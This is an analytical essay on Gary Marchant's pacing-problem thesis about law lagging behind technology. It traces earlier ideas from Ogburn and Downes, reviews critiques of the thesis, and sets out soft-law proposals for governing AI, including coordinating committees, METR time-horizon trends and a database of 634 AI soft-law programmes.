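# Gary Marchant's pacing problem thesis: its origins, its argument and its application to AI

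## Earlier accounts of legal lag and Larry Downes's law of disruption

The pacing problem is the gap that opens when technology changes faster than legislation, regulation and case law can respond. Some technologies are then governed by rules that suited earlier products, and others receive no meaningful oversight.

The phrase is most closely associated with Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University. He conceived and directed the Pacing Project with two colleagues there, Braden Allenby from engineering and Joseph Herkert from the School of Letters and Sciences. The university's Lincoln Center for Applied Ethics funded the project for its first few years, and it led to Marchant, Allenby and Herkert's *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011). People had complained that law trails technology long before the project began, and the business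 writer Larry Downes had already turned the complaint into a slogan.

In this debate, hard law means rules that a government can enforce directly, such as statutes, regulations, treaties and court rulings. Soft law sets substantive expectations that government does not directly enforce. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Future of Regulation* gives private standards, guidelines, codes of conduct and principles as examples. Soft law began as a concept in international law, and scholars later applied it to domestic regulation.

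Hard law is slow partly because of the procedures for making it. In the United States, both houses of Congress must pass a federal statute in the same words, and the president must normally sign it. Amending the statute requires the same steps. Agencies fill in the detail with rules. An agency typically publishes a proposal, invites comments, responds to them and issues a final rule, which opponents can then challenge in court. To revise the rule, the agency usually has to repeat the procedure. Courts make law through precedent. Judges follow earlier decisions unless they find a reason to distinguish or overrule them, which they can do only when somebody brings a case.

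### Ogburn's cultural lag

In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn gave the older idea its best-known form, which he called "cultural lag". He distinguished material culture (houses, factories, machines, manufactured goods) from "adaptive culture" (the customs, beliefs, laws and governments through which people adjust to material things). He argued that material culture usually changes first and adaptive culture follows after a delay, during which people live under arrangements that fit the old conditions better than the new ones.

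Ogburn wanted to measure the delay. His method was to describe the old conditions and rules, do the same for the new ones, and show that the old rules fitted the new conditions badly. The lag was the time between the change in conditions and the change in rules. His first illustration was American forestry. Clearing trees made sense for a small population surrounded by woodland. By his reckoning, an extensive conservation movement should have begun around the 1870s, but conservation policy did not start before 1904, which gave a lag of at least a quarter of a century.

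His main test was compensation for industrial accidents. Machines had made work far more dangerous, and he used an estimate of about 25,000 fatal industrial accidents in the United States in 1913. Yet Howard Community College's *Sources of Social Change* explains that the law of negligence restricted whom an injured worker could sue and left many without adequate compensation. An Illinois commission found that only 53 per cent of the injured workers who received compensation got it within two years, and legal expenses took between 10 and 50 per cent of awards. Later workmen's compensation statutes made payment almost automatic.

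The weak point is the first of the two dates, because the moment when legislators *should* have acted, unlike the date of enactment, is a matter of judgement. Ogburn admitted that he found it hard to locate in the forestry case. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* traces the popularity of his hypothesis from the 1920s through the 1950s despite sound criticism of its subjectivity. Briggle and Mitcham, in *Cultural Lag*, add that adjusting to technology involves decisions about what a good life and an ideal society are, and is not simply a technical matter of "catching up". The same difficulty applies to the pacing problem, because calling a law ten years out of date assumes a view of what the law ought to have been ten years ago.

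Ogburn did not claim that material change always comes first, and he thought that each lag needed its own measurement. But he expected lags to pile up if material culture kept changing faster, perhaps until people swept the old arrangements away all at once, which he suggested should probably be called a "revolution".

### Warnings to government in 1986 and 2003

In 1986 Congress's advisory body on technology, the Office of Technology Assessment, raised the same worry in *Intellectual Property Rights in an Age of Electronics and Information*. The Office examined how video recorders, computer programs, electronic databases and telecommunications networks were affecting copyright. It concluded that changes in information technology would "antiquate" many existing policy mechanisms, and that even if Congress acted at once, it would have to be ready to act again within a decade. Marchant later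 quoted the report's statement that "technological change is now outpacing the legal structure that governs the system."

Marchant also cited Steven Popper, whose 2003 analysis for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises government, described a "growing divergence between time cycles of government and those of technology development". Popper saw two bad choices for governments. They could respond faster and risk acting (or failing to act) without enough thought, or they could keep their usual pace and matter less. This is a better account of the trade-off than most because it includes the risks of responding faster.

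Both passages are informed judgements, and Marchant used them as such. The Office of Technology Assessment was studying one field, intellectual property, where copying machines directly affect what the law protects. Popper was diagnosing a trend in government. Neither passage establishes a general rate at which law falls behind.

### Downes's law of disruption

Downes told Bob Morris, in the interview *Larry Downes*, that he came to law from business, starting his legal studies at the University of Chicago ten years into his career and then clerking for the federal judge Richard Posner. In 1998 he and Chunka Mui published *Unleashing the Killer App*, a bestseller for executives about new uses of technology that upend existing markets. It contained the first version of the law of disruption, which did not mention legal systems: "Social, political, and economic systems change incrementally,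 but technology changes exponentially."

In *Understanding Second-Order Effects*, the first chapter of his 2009 book *The Laws of Disruption*, Downes wrote that "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". He meant this as the third of three connected principles, the other two of which mainly explain the technological change.

Moore's law is named after Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, who predicted in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling at short, regular intervals. Downes restated it as a doubling of processing power every twelve to eighteen months at constant price. If the doubling time is T years, power grows by a factor of 2^(t/T) over t years. Over a decade, that is about a thousandfold if T is one year and about a hundredfold if T is eighteen months. In 2015 Downes put the doubling time at roughly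 two years, which gives 32-fold growth over a decade. He could also point to actual prices. In 1980 IBM sold disks holding about 1.2 gigabytes for $200,000, and by 2009 Wal-Mart was selling 4-gigabyte drives for $5, so the cost of a gigabyte had halved roughly every twenty months.

Metcalfe's law, named after the networking pioneer Robert Metcalfe, holds in Downes's version that a network's usefulness equals the square of its number of users. Two telephones allow two possible calls, one in each direction; a third telephone adds four more, and the millionth adds about two million. Downes called this growth exponential, which is imprecise because a square grows more slowly than an exponential. But the combined effect of the laws can be exponential. If cheap hardware lets the number of users double every year, the network's value quadruples every year.

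Moore's law makes new applications cheap to supply, and Metcalfe's law helps them spread. Skype signed up 400 million users in its first five years because its customers had already paid for the network. Institutions have no comparable mechanism. Downes pointed to two-chamber legislatures, redundant checks and lobbies that stalemate one another, though he conceded that these controls reduce the risk of tyranny. He thought judges were even less able to update the law. Most are generalists, they have limited access to technical expertise, and they can decide only the dispute in front of them. In the Betamax case of 1984, the US Supreme Court refused the film studios' request to ban the video recorder and left any new rule to Congress. The example fits his argument a little awkwardly, because the court's restraint kept the new technology on sale.

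Downes's 2008 blog post *Dog Bites Man* better illustrates the strain. Courts in the United States and France had just reached opposite conclusions, on nearly identical facts, about eBay's liability for goods sold through its marketplace. Downes saw "really no solution to this growing problem". He argued that law changes slowly by design, and that this works until a breakthrough technology arrives.

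Downes nonetheless proposed ambitious remedies. According to Morris's review, *The Laws of Disruption*, the 2009 book set out nine principles as the foundation for a new legal system. Downes wanted to reverse the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, reset copyright terms and restore fair use. In the interview he called law the greatest single impediment to innovation in every industry, and guessed that digital life would develop its own forms of law rather than reform existing regulation.

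In *Fewer, Faster, Smarter* (2015), Downes told policymakers to ask what problem a regulation had originally solved and whether that problem still existed. He advised them to watch new markets and collect data before intervening, then try small experiments with quick feedback. He expected platforms to do much of the policing through ratings of buyers, sellers, drivers and passengers, with government as regulator of last resort. His main example was Amazon's request to test delivery drones. The Federal Aviation Administration took nearly a year to grant an exemption, and by then the approved model was obsolete.

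### A maxim rather than a measurement

In *Larry Downes, The Laws of Disruption*, a review for the *International Journal of Communication*, Selby (2010) admired the book's clarity but found its prescriptions thin. She noted that Downes was building on Joseph Schumpeter's "creative destruction" of 1942 and Thomas Kuhn's 1962 account of paradigm shifts, and had not originated the concept. She thought that he oversimplified, and that his trust in markets led him to neglect the pitfalls of proposals such as letting people buy and sell their privacy rights. She also pointed out that the copyright act he wanted to reverse had passed the Senate unanimously.

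Selby could have taken that last objection further. Congress did update copyright law for digital technology in the 1998 act, twelve years after the Office of Technology Assessment had told it to expect more legislation. In this instance Downes objected to the content of the law, and a faster Congress would not have resolved his complaint.

Only the technological half of Downes's law of disruption rests on measurement. Engineers can count transistors and shoppers can compare the price of storage, but Downes proposed no unit or rate for legal change, so nobody can measure the gap between the two. His evidence about institutions is a set of historical cases, including the steam engine and the stirrup, which he credited with bringing about feudalism. He picked them because upheaval followed. He also wrote that social systems eventually break down and people dramatically reinvent them, which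 is hard to reconcile with his law's claim that they change incrementally. Downes's law is a maxim, as he came close to conceding when he said that it "codifies" the lessons of a thousand years of killer apps. It is useful for directing attention, but it cannot show that law in general *must* fall behind. In a later book, Fairfield takes the opposite view, that law is itself a social technology for regulating behaviour as tools change, and that people can build legal systems that keep up.

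Marchant's citations suggest that he did not get the idea from Downes, although he could have, since *The Laws of Disruption* appeared two years before the 2011 volume. His founding chapter draws on the futurist Ray Kurzweil for accelerating technology, on the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses for law's difficulty in keeping up, and on the 1986 and 2003 reports. The volume's index of names includes Popper and Schumpeter but neither Downes nor Ogburn. Without better evidence of borrowing, Downes's law and Marchant's thesis are best read as parallel statements that draw on some of the same earlier ideas. They also differ in substance, since Downes described institutions as changing incrementally, while Marchant argued that legal institutions were slowing down.

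### Thierer and the case for light regulation

Adam Thierer, a senior research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, later linked the two. In an essay first published in The Bridge (2018), he called the pacing problem "the great equalizer" in debates over governing technology, because it forces governments to rethink how they regulate. He thought Downes had stated the problem best, but noted that Downes saw it as closer to a benefit. Thierer gave three causes: innovations that combine to produce further innovations, citizens who quickly come to expect better tools, and a government too dysfunctional to adapt.

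Thierer opposed the argument for acting early. David Collingridge had observed in 1980 that a technology's social consequences are hard to foresee while it is still easy to control, and that it has become hard to control by the time they are clear. Many scholars infer from this that governments should step in sooner. Thierer replied that such calls are usually vague and amount to the precautionary principle, under which developers must prove an innovation harmless before they may proceed. He had criticized that mindset in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), which *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites in support of the view that the urge to legislate is often stronger than the case for it. Thierer did not think technology would abolish the state, though. He wrote that governments use new tools too, and he expected societies to "muddle through".

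The vocabularies have since merged. *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, combines the pacing problem with "concurrent technological revolutions", a phrase from the first sentence of Marchant's 2011 chapter. Marchant and Thierer also partly agree on policy. Both recommend soft law, and Marchant too thought that regulating a technology such as nanotechnology too early could be a mistake.

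For Thierer, the gap is mainly a reason for governments to give up controls they can no longer operate well. Marchant, by contrast, wanted the oversight to work. He thought it highly unlikely that anyone would slow science down, so he looked for ways to make legal institutions quicker. In the closing chapter of the 2011 volume, he wrote that "some new form of regulatory agency may be needed". Thierer counted proposals for new agencies to oversee AI and robotics among the precautionary measures he opposed.

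## The pacing problem as argued in the 2011 book

Marchant argued for quicker legal institutions in the second chapter of the book that grew out of the Pacing Project. The Lincoln Center and the National Science Foundation, a US government agency that funds academic research, supported the work. Marchant and colleagues arranged the thirteen chapters to cover the problem first, then studies of how oversight works, and then a "toolbox" of solutions.

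Allenby's opening chapter treats technologies as interacting systems. His historical example is the railway, which unpredictably changed institutions, the economy, culture and politics. He expected similar upheaval from nanotechnology, biotechnology, robotics, computing and applied cognitive science, with the added difficulty that these technologies combine in unexpected ways. This problem is separate from speed, because a rule written for one technology can miss the effects of its combination with another, no matter how quickly lawmakers pass it.

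Herkert asked whether emerging technologies need new ethical concepts or only stretch the old ones. His examples were humanoid robots and pervasive computing, meaning networked devices built into homes, schools and workplaces. Robots raise familiar questions about product safety, but also questions about moral agency and human identity. According to the introduction to the volume by Marchant and colleagues, Herkert found that promoters of new technologies were willing to abandon concepts such as human agency when these might impede progress. He thought critics concentrated on whether ethical deliberation was timely and open to enough people. He looked for a middle course in moral imagination and preventive ethics.

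Marchant himself argued that technology is accelerating exponentially, that legal frameworks are designed for a static world, and that legislatures, agencies and courts are slowing down. He concluded that the law must become more adaptive.

### Exponential growth and the need for law

Marchant supported the first premise with a long list of statistics. Many give a starting and a finishing value, which is enough to calculate a doubling time. A quantity that grows from A to B in t years doubles every t × ln 2 / ln(B/A) years. The number of internet hosts (computers connected to the network) grew about 2.5 million-fold between 1981 and 2008. That is roughly 21 doublings in 27 years, or one every 15 months. Patent filings growing at 4.7 per cent a year take about 15 years to double.

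| Measure | Marchant's figures | Approximate doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Internet hosts | 213 (1981) to 541,677,360 (2008) | 15 months |
| DNA sequences in the GenBank database | 606 (1982) to 108,431,692 (2009) | 19 months |
| US nanotechnology patents | 45 (1990) to 500 (2002) | 3.5 years |
| Resolution of CT brain scanners | 4.0 mm (1972) to 0.06 mm (1999) | 4.5 years |
| Patent filings worldwide | 4.7% growth a year (1995–2005) | 15 years |
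| "Important discoveries" | Doubling over the last 250 years | 20 years |

All six quantities grew exponentially, so the word "exponential" alone reveals little about how fast the law has to move. Steady doubling also doesn't mean that the rate of growth is rising. If important discoveries have doubled every 20 years for 250 years, lawmakers in 1800 faced the same proportional rate of change as lawmakers in 2000. The patent figures do show the growth rate rising from its 1883–1959 level of 1.99 per cent a year. But patent filings partly measure legal activity, and Marchant himself reported that IBM had more lawyers than engineers working on nanotechnology.

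A larger difficulty is that none of these counts measures the need for new law. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, offered a better test, arguing that the technologies with the most direct effect on law are those that make new forms of conduct possible. In vitro fertilisation did this, unlike the electric can opener, because it created an embryo outside the body, a situation existing rules were not written to address. In an earlier article, *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, she complained that people seldom define what it would mean for law to "keep up", and pointed out that most technological developments do not require it to catch up. The law of murder, for example, already covers a killing with a newly designed device.

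By that test, a doubling of internet hosts may require no new law. Scale can matter, since copying music becomes a different problem when millions of people can do it, but the need for new law does not rise steadily with scale, and a growth curve cannot show how the two are related.

Marchant's more direct evidence is fourteen quotations about nanotechnology, the life sciences and computing, nearly all of them complaints that law or policy had fallen behind. They show that the worry was widespread, but they are weaker as independent evidence because two of the statements on the life sciences, from 2001 and 2002, list the same three issues in almost the same words.

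The thesis could hold with a weaker premise. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Vigilance in a Changing World*, the legal scholar Cristie Ford argues that innovation has a "persistently corrosive effect on regulatory fit and effectiveness over time." Ordinary, steady innovation would be enough to have this effect if nobody maintained the rules.

### Ozone and the Delaney Clause

Marchant's main example of a static law concerns ozone, a component of smog. The US Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set limits on certain pollutants in outdoor air, which the states must meet. By 1990 Congress had repeatedly failed to make the states comply, so it enacted a graduated scale. The mandatory measures became more demanding the further an area was from meeting the limit and the longer it needed to get there.

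Congress tied the scale to the limit then in force, 0.12 parts per million averaged over one hour, but the same statute required the EPA to review that limit every five years. In 1997 the agency changed both the number and the averaging period, to 0.08 parts per million over eight hours. An area could now exceed the new limit while meeting the old one, and the scale had no category for such an area. Extensive litigation and regulatory revision followed.

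The change came through a review that Congress itself had ordered, so fast technology had little to do with the problem. Congress could have avoided it by expressing the scale as percentages above whatever limit applied at the time. Marchant called the case a textbook example of failing to anticipate likely change, and that is fair, but the failure was a drafting error. Congress also had a reason for making the scale rigid. It wanted requirements that states could not easily evade, and a more flexible scale might have given them more room to do so.

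The Delaney Clause, a 1958 amendment to the food and drug laws, prohibited any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. At the time, scientists thought carcinogens were rare and that regulators could remove them from the diet completely. They soon had evidence that at least half of all chemicals could cause some form of cancer in animals at very high doses, and that almost every additive contained traces of possible carcinogens. The EPA and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts repeatedly ruled that only Congress could change the clause.

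Congress amended the clause in 1996, 38 years after enacting it, but only to remove pesticide residues from it. The ban on carcinogenic additives still stands, and in January 2025 the FDA relied on it to withdraw approval for the food dye Red No. 3.

Law did trail science here, but the delay was political. Regulators had identified the problem and proposed a way around it long before 1996. The change needed enough members of Congress willing to vote to allow some carcinogens in food. That vote was probably never attractive, and faster drafting would not have made more members willing to cast it.

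Marchant's argument was stronger for technologies that had no comprehensive regulatory framework, such as assisted reproduction, genetic testing and new forms of surveillance, because people were doing things that legislators had not considered. Existing law still applied to these activities, however, and doctors and laboratories could face ordinary negligence claims.

### Are legal institutions slowing down?

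Congress can deal with only a small share of the issues before it, and Marchant argued that it chooses which ones based on headlines and apparent urgency. It often acts only after a disaster, and may then leave the subject alone for decades. When he wrote, every US environmental statute was overdue for reauthorisation.

A court case can take years to reach a final appeal. In 2001 the federal appeals court in Washington noted that it was judging what Microsoft had done six years earlier, and that "six years seems like an eternity in the computer industry". The judges feared that by the time a court established liability, the products and the market would have changed.

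These are good reasons to call Congress and the courts slow, but they do not show that either has become *slower*, which is what the premise asserts. The Microsoft case also shows that courts can apply an old law to new facts. The judges applied the Sherman Act of 1890 to web browsers and upheld the finding that Microsoft had unlawfully maintained a monopoly. The delay did more damage to the remedy than to the ruling, because no order could restore the market of the mid-1990s.

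Marchant did argue that agencies were becoming slower. Agency rulemaking slows as procedural, analytical and litigation burdens accumulate, a process called ossification, of which the legal scholar Thomas McGarity gave the classic account in 1992. Congress and presidents require agencies to analyse costs, benefits and environmental effects. Courts can strike down a rule if they find its reasoning inadequate, so agency lawyers prepare each one for the lawsuit they expect. Rules then take more work to make, and agencies avoid issuing new ones or revising old ones. Gregory Dickinson, in *Law Proofing the Future*, adds that agencies turn instead to guidance documents and informal enforcement, which are less transparent. On his account, part of the apparent slowdown is a shift to other forms of regulation.

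Marchant wrote that rulemaking had slowed at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, and that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had apparently retreated from it altogether. He acknowledged that scholars disputed the extent and causes of ossification. In 2000, William Jordan had looked at rules that judges sent back to agencies and found that the agencies usually achieved their aims anyway. Stephen Johnson asked in the title of his 2008 study of EPA rulemaking whether ossification had ended.

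The dispute continued in 2012, when Jason and Susan Yackee published a study of Interior Department regulations from 1950 to 1990. They found little evidence that procedure had stopped the department from making many rules fairly quickly. Richard Pierce replied that ossification is real but affects the important, contested rules, so it will not show up in a count full of routine ones. His reply fits Marchant's examples, since workplace and vehicle safety rules can impose large costs on industry. The evidence supports a slowdown in costly rulemaking at some agencies, but not a general slowing of law.

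### Marchant's inference and his nine remedies

Marchant thought it was unrealistic to slow science down, especially for technologies with economic, psychological or military value, and concluded that the law had to adapt. In his introduction to the volume by Marchant and colleagues, Andrew Askland considered another option, which was to accept the lag. Lawmakers would largely ignore a technology until it approached the market, leaving earlier disputes to contract, injury and intellectual property cases. Askland objected that lawyers will understand a technology better if they follow it from the beginning, and that by the time a product appears, other systems may depend on its design so heavily that the law can no longer change it.

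Marchant's concessions nevertheless give some support to waiting. He accepted that premature rules can lock in inferior technology and that slow law provides stability. He thought nanotechnology too uncertain to regulate in 2011, when even its definition was unsettled. He also mentioned the early lawsuits over silicone breast implants, in which judges and juries had to decide whether the implants were safe before scientists had adequate data. He regarded all of these as exceptions to a general problem. But if delay is sometimes useful, a gap between law and technology is not always harmful, and Marchant offered no rule for telling harmful delays from useful ones.

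His nine remedies were faster rulemaking procedures, self-regulation under an agency's supervision, single-issue statutes, specialised courts, sunset clauses, periodic reviews, independent institutions, adaptive management (a method from ecology of continually adjusting in response to feedback) and principles-based regulation.

Direct final rulemaking is his example of a faster procedure. An agency issues a final rule without first inviting public comment. If the agency receives substantial objections, it withdraws the rule and must then go through the ordinary process. In a later chapter, Lyn Gaudet and Marchant found the method suitable for minor changes, such as clearing up ambiguous wording, but problematic for rules with significant effects. Rules on emerging technologies will often have such effects.

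A sunset clause makes a statute expire on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it, so political deadlock removes the old law instead of preserving it. Gaudet and Marchant admitted that legislatures often re-enact expiring rules without careful reconsideration. A deadlocked legislature could also let a useful protection lapse.

Periodic review leaves a rule in force but requires officials to reconsider it. In 1990 California ordered carmakers to begin selling zero-emission vehicles in model year 1998, with a review every two years. The reviews led to many delays and revisions. Marchant thought the reviews had caused instability and strategic behaviour, but had let the programme adjust to changing expectations about what was feasible. In his ozone example, a compulsory review made the 1990 scale obsolete, which suggests that reviewing one part of a statute helps only if the rest can change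 with it.

Under principles-based regulation, officials set general aims and leave companies to work out how to meet them. UK financial regulators had made the main attempt at this approach. Ruth Carter and Marchant argued in the book that principles adapt to new practices at lower cost than detailed rules. They also warned that vague principles leave companies uncertain, that regulators need more information and cooperation from the companies they oversee, and that principles can become rules over time.

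Several of the nine remedies, including sunset clauses, independent institutions and single-issue statutes, would normally need legislation, so they depend on a legislature that Marchant described as gridlocked. Supervised self-regulation depends on it less, though he noted concerns about accountability and the lack of public participation.

### Bennett Moses on the race metaphor

Marchant cited Bennett Moses for the growing gap, but her article sits uneasily with the idea of one gap. In *Recurring Dilemmas*, Bennett Moses distinguished four legal problems that follow technological change:

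- A new activity may need a special law to ban, restrict or encourage it.
- It may be unclear how existing law applies to the activity.
- Existing rules may cover too much or too little, because their authors did not have the technology in mind.
- A rule may become obsolete because its justification no longer holds.

Marchant listed four possible results of law failing to keep pace: a need for special laws, uncertainty about how existing law applies, rules that fit some cases badly, and obsolete rules. The Delaney Clause became obsolete when the belief that carcinogens were rare proved false. Assisted reproduction raised the question of special laws. Marchant also complained that patent law applies the same rules to very different technologies, which is an example of rules that fit some cases badly. Distinguishing these results matters because they need different remedies. A court can sometimes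 settle an uncertainty in one judgment, but a subsidy or a new licensing system needs legislation.

Bennett Moses also criticised the metaphor of law losing a race with technology. It treats each as being at a measurable stage of progress, and she found nothing in the literature to justify this. She did not dismiss the metaphor entirely, since many legal problems do arise in new technological contexts. Marchant could best reply that each of Bennett Moses's four problems lasts longer when institutions respond slowly. Pace would then aggravate several problems, which is easier to defend than the claim that a single gap is widening.

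She also warned in her chapter of the 2011 book that separate laws for each technology may leave gaps, cost more to administer, assume that a temporary state of technology will last and favour narrow groups. These concerns apply directly to Marchant's proposal for single-issue statutes. She recommended deciding case by case whether to write such laws.

### Fairfield and Dickinson

The law professor Joshua Fairfield argues in *Runaway Technology* that law is often well ahead of technology, and that lawyers and judges sometimes wait years for a technology to mature because they think acting too early would be a mistake. He calls the claim that law cannot keep up "propaganda" from technology companies that want to avoid responsibility for the damage they cause. He also considers it a particularly American problem, since many other countries do regulate new technologies.

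The story is not false just because companies may well profit from it. Marchant also had some evidence from outside the United States. He thought complex procedures were slowing regulation in the European Union too, and that the Union's "Better Regulation" programme had achieved no major success against the pacing problem. Fairfield and Marchant disagree less than Fairfield's language suggests. Fairfield warns that the disconnect between society and its tools will keep growing unless people begin to overhaul the law now, and Marchant wrote his list of remedies for much the same reason.

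Dickinson disagrees with Marchant about how the law should respond. He accepts that legislation and rulemaking are slow and tend to ossify, but he concludes in *Law Proofing the Future* that legal change in response to new technology should be "rare, modest, and general", with courts applying long-standing principles to new facts. For example, defamation law already had a test to apply when ChatGPT falsely stated that an Australian mayor had gone to prison for bribery. A company is liable if it is at fault in publishing a damaging falsehood, including by designing its product carelessly or by continuing to publish the falsehood after learning of the error.

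He contrasts this with early laws on elevators. Many states barred anyone under eighteen from operating one that travelled faster than 200 feet per minute. Minnesota required licensed attendants, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people. Detailed rules of this kind become outdated faster than a duty to take reasonable care. Marchant's interest in principles-based regulation shows that he saw the same advantage in general standards.

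The disagreement is mainly about courts. Marchant thought them slow and bound by precedent. Lawsuits also usually follow an injury, so they are a poor substitute for checking a genetic test before doctors rely on it. Dickinson's case study partly supports Marchant too. Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986 to deal with hackers, and ten years later extended it to practically any computer connected to the internet. Its ban on exceeding "authorized access" could then arguably cover an employee who checked private email at work. Dickinson reasonably blames sweeping legislation, but the federal appeals courts disagreed for years about what exceeding authorized access meant, and the Supreme Court did not settle on a narrow reading until 2021.

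## Soft law as Marchant's answer for AI

In 2011 Marchant listed supervised self-regulation as just one of nine remedies. By 2019 he expected soft law to be the main way of governing AI, at least in the short term. He had come to take soft law seriously through nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at scales of billionths of a metre.

Marchant told the Carnegie Council (2021), an ethics institute in New York, that an off-the-record meeting with US federal agencies some 15 years earlier had been a "wake-up call". Every agency said it would have to rely on soft law in the short term. A regulation needs agreed definitions and methods of measurement, and the agencies thought these would take ten years to develop.

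Ten years was optimistic, since Marchant wrote in the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021) that the United States still had no hard law specific to nanotechnology. He overstated this slightly, because a 2017 EPA rule required companies to report information about the nanoscale chemicals they made, though it set no limits on making them.

Meanwhile, soft law had multiplied. By Marchant's count, a company working with nanotechnology could face about eight different risk-management standards, depending on where it operated. His first major proposal was therefore about coordinating soft law.

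### The governance coordinating committee

In 2013, Marchant and Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, proposed a coordinating committee for each emerging technology in *Governing the Governance of Emerging Technologies*. Their 2015 article in Issues in Science and Technology, *Coordinating Technology Governance*, set out the idea more fully and compared the committee to an orchestra conductor. The committee would collect all the existing programmes in one place, look for gaps and contradictions, and bring the interested parties together to deal with them, but it would not make rules. It would also warn of new problems and answer questions from the press and the public. With drones, for example, it might point out privacy concerns that the Federal Aviation Administration would not address, then consult companies, legislators and campaigners about a solution.

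The committee would have to try soft law first and recommend legislation only if nothing else was possible or sufficient. Marchant and Wallach thought the committee could press an industry to govern itself by warning that legislation would be more bureaucratic.

They did not settle the membership, but suggested a paid staff, a widely respected leader (perhaps retired from industry, government, the military or academia) and a steering committee of officials, companies, campaign groups, scientists, social scientists and members of the public. Funding could come from Congress, a foundation or a mix of public and industry money. They were wary of relying on industry money alone, with good reason. The closest precedent, the International Council on Nanotechnology, got most of its funding from companies paying $50,000 a year, and some campaign groups were reluctant to take part.

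Marchant and Wallach recommended AI as a pilot because opinions about it were not yet fixed. In *An Agile Ethical/Legal Model for the International and National Governance of AI* (2018), Wallach and Marchant extended the plan to a global committee with national or regional counterparts. The International Congress for the Governance of AI (ICGAI) took up the same aims. Its organisers planned a large meeting in Prague in April 2020, but the pandemic reduced it to a series of online events in 2021. The congress did not create the committee, and its main product was a proposal for another body, a Global Governance Network for AI. The idea spread nonetheless. The Global Solutions Initiative later published a plan, citing Wallach and Marchant, for a G20 coordinating committee, and the United Nations appointed an advisory body on AI in 2023.

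Marchant and Wallach saw that the committee would be hard to start, partly because it would need credibility to gain influence and influence to gain credibility. Coordination also solves only part of the problem. The committee could tell a company which of several codes to follow, but the company would still need a reason to follow any of them.

### Why Marchant thought regulation would fit AI badly

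*"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Marchant, 2019) opens with Elon Musk's call to regulate AI "like we do food, drugs, aircraft & cars". Marchant replied that governments regulate those products in very different ways, and that AI is harder to assign to a regulator than any of them because it crosses industries and the jurisdictions of many agencies. Some of its risks, he wrote, fall outside every agency's remit, including technological unemployment, biased algorithms, relationships between people and machines, and existential risk from a future superintelligence. He also argued that AI develops too fast for any traditional regulatory system, that its risks are highly uncertain, and that competing governments are reluctant to impede innovation.

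Marchant concluded that comprehensive regulation would not come for some time, unless a disaster provoked a drastic and badly designed response. He supported regulating particular uses where that was feasible. Soft law, which he called a "second-best" approach, would have to cover the rest. Thierer also recommended soft law but was much more content to see government do less.

The argument about remits is persuasive for existential risk but weaker for biased algorithms. US federal law already forbids employers to discriminate, whatever tool they use to choose staff, and in 2023 four US agencies announced that they would apply existing law to automated systems. Nor does a missing remit favor soft law in particular, since a legislature can create an agency or widen an existing one's powers. Marchant's answer was that legislatures wouldn't do so; he told the Carnegie Council that proposed AI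 statutes and agencies "never actually get adopted".

The European Union adopted an AI statute in 2024, but Marchant's prediction has held up better in the United States. *Governing AI Without Agencies* still predicts that soft law will be a primary mechanism there in the near term, partly because federal AI policy changes with each president and the states are producing a patchwork of rules.

### What a doubling time of 3.6 months implies

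In 2019 Marchant asserted that AI was advancing faster than regulation, but he did not measure how fast it was advancing. In 2025 Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, introduced a measure called the "time horizon" in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, then estimated how long a task could be before a model's success rate fell to 50 per cent. A model with a one-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take those people an hour.

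In November 2026 METR reported that AI models' time horizons, measured mostly on software tasks, were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon had been about an hour in March 2025, and by the time of the report public models reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks.

A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold in a year. If the trend held while an agency spent three years writing a detailed rule around the abilities of current models, horizons would be about a thousand times longer by the time the rule took effect. This growth is much better evidence for Marchant's premise about speed than the counts of patents and internet hosts he used in 2011.

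The time-horizon measure does not show how much law has to change. A ban on discriminatory hiring needs no amendment when the horizon grows from 13 hours to 27, but a safety rule written on the assumption that a person checks every step might fail once a system can work alone for a day. Bennett Moses's test turns on whether a new ability makes new conduct possible, which cannot be read from a doubling time. The measure also covers mostly software work, uses a success rate too low for any hospital to accept, and does not track how quickly hospitals or banks adopt the technology.

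Soft law can be slow too. The IEEE, a large engineering society that also sets standards, launched its AI ethics initiative in 2016, and Marchant reported that it planned to finish fourteen standards by the end of 2021. It did not approve the one on algorithmic bias until 2024. Many federal rules take less time. A company can rewrite its own principles quickly, but a standard takes years if many parties have to agree on it, and outsiders are most likely to trust standards made that way.

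### The database of 634 programmes

Marchant and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, a policy researcher at Arizona State, next tried to find out what AI soft law already existed. This was part of a larger project that also commissioned histories of soft law in earlier technologies. Gutierrez, Marchant and Michael (2021) disclosed that the Charles Koch Foundation paid for the project. Charles Koch, an American industrialist, has long funded groups that favour limited regulation. According to a funding statement in the special issue they edited, the foundation had no role in design, data collection or analysis. However, two staff members of the Charles Koch Institute contributed an article, which recommended hard law for government use of facial recognition and soft law for commercial use.

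*Soft law 2.0*, a post by the project team on the OECD's AI website, describes how they built the database. They searched worldwide for programmes that met their definition of soft law, dealt with AI governance and had appeared by the end of 2019. They found 634 programmes, recorded 14 variables about each and labelled the texts with 93 themes and sub-themes. Gutierrez acknowledged that they had searched mainly in English, using Google Translate for some programmes in other languages, so the regional figures should be read with some caution.

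| Type of programme | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations and strategies | 344 | 54.3% |
| Principles | 158 | 24.9% |
| Standards | 60 | 9.5% |
| Professional guidelines and codes of conduct | 23 | 3.6% |
| Partnerships | 21 | 3.3% |
| Certification and voluntary programmes | 16 | 2.5% |
| Voluntary moratoriums and bans | 12 | 1.9% |

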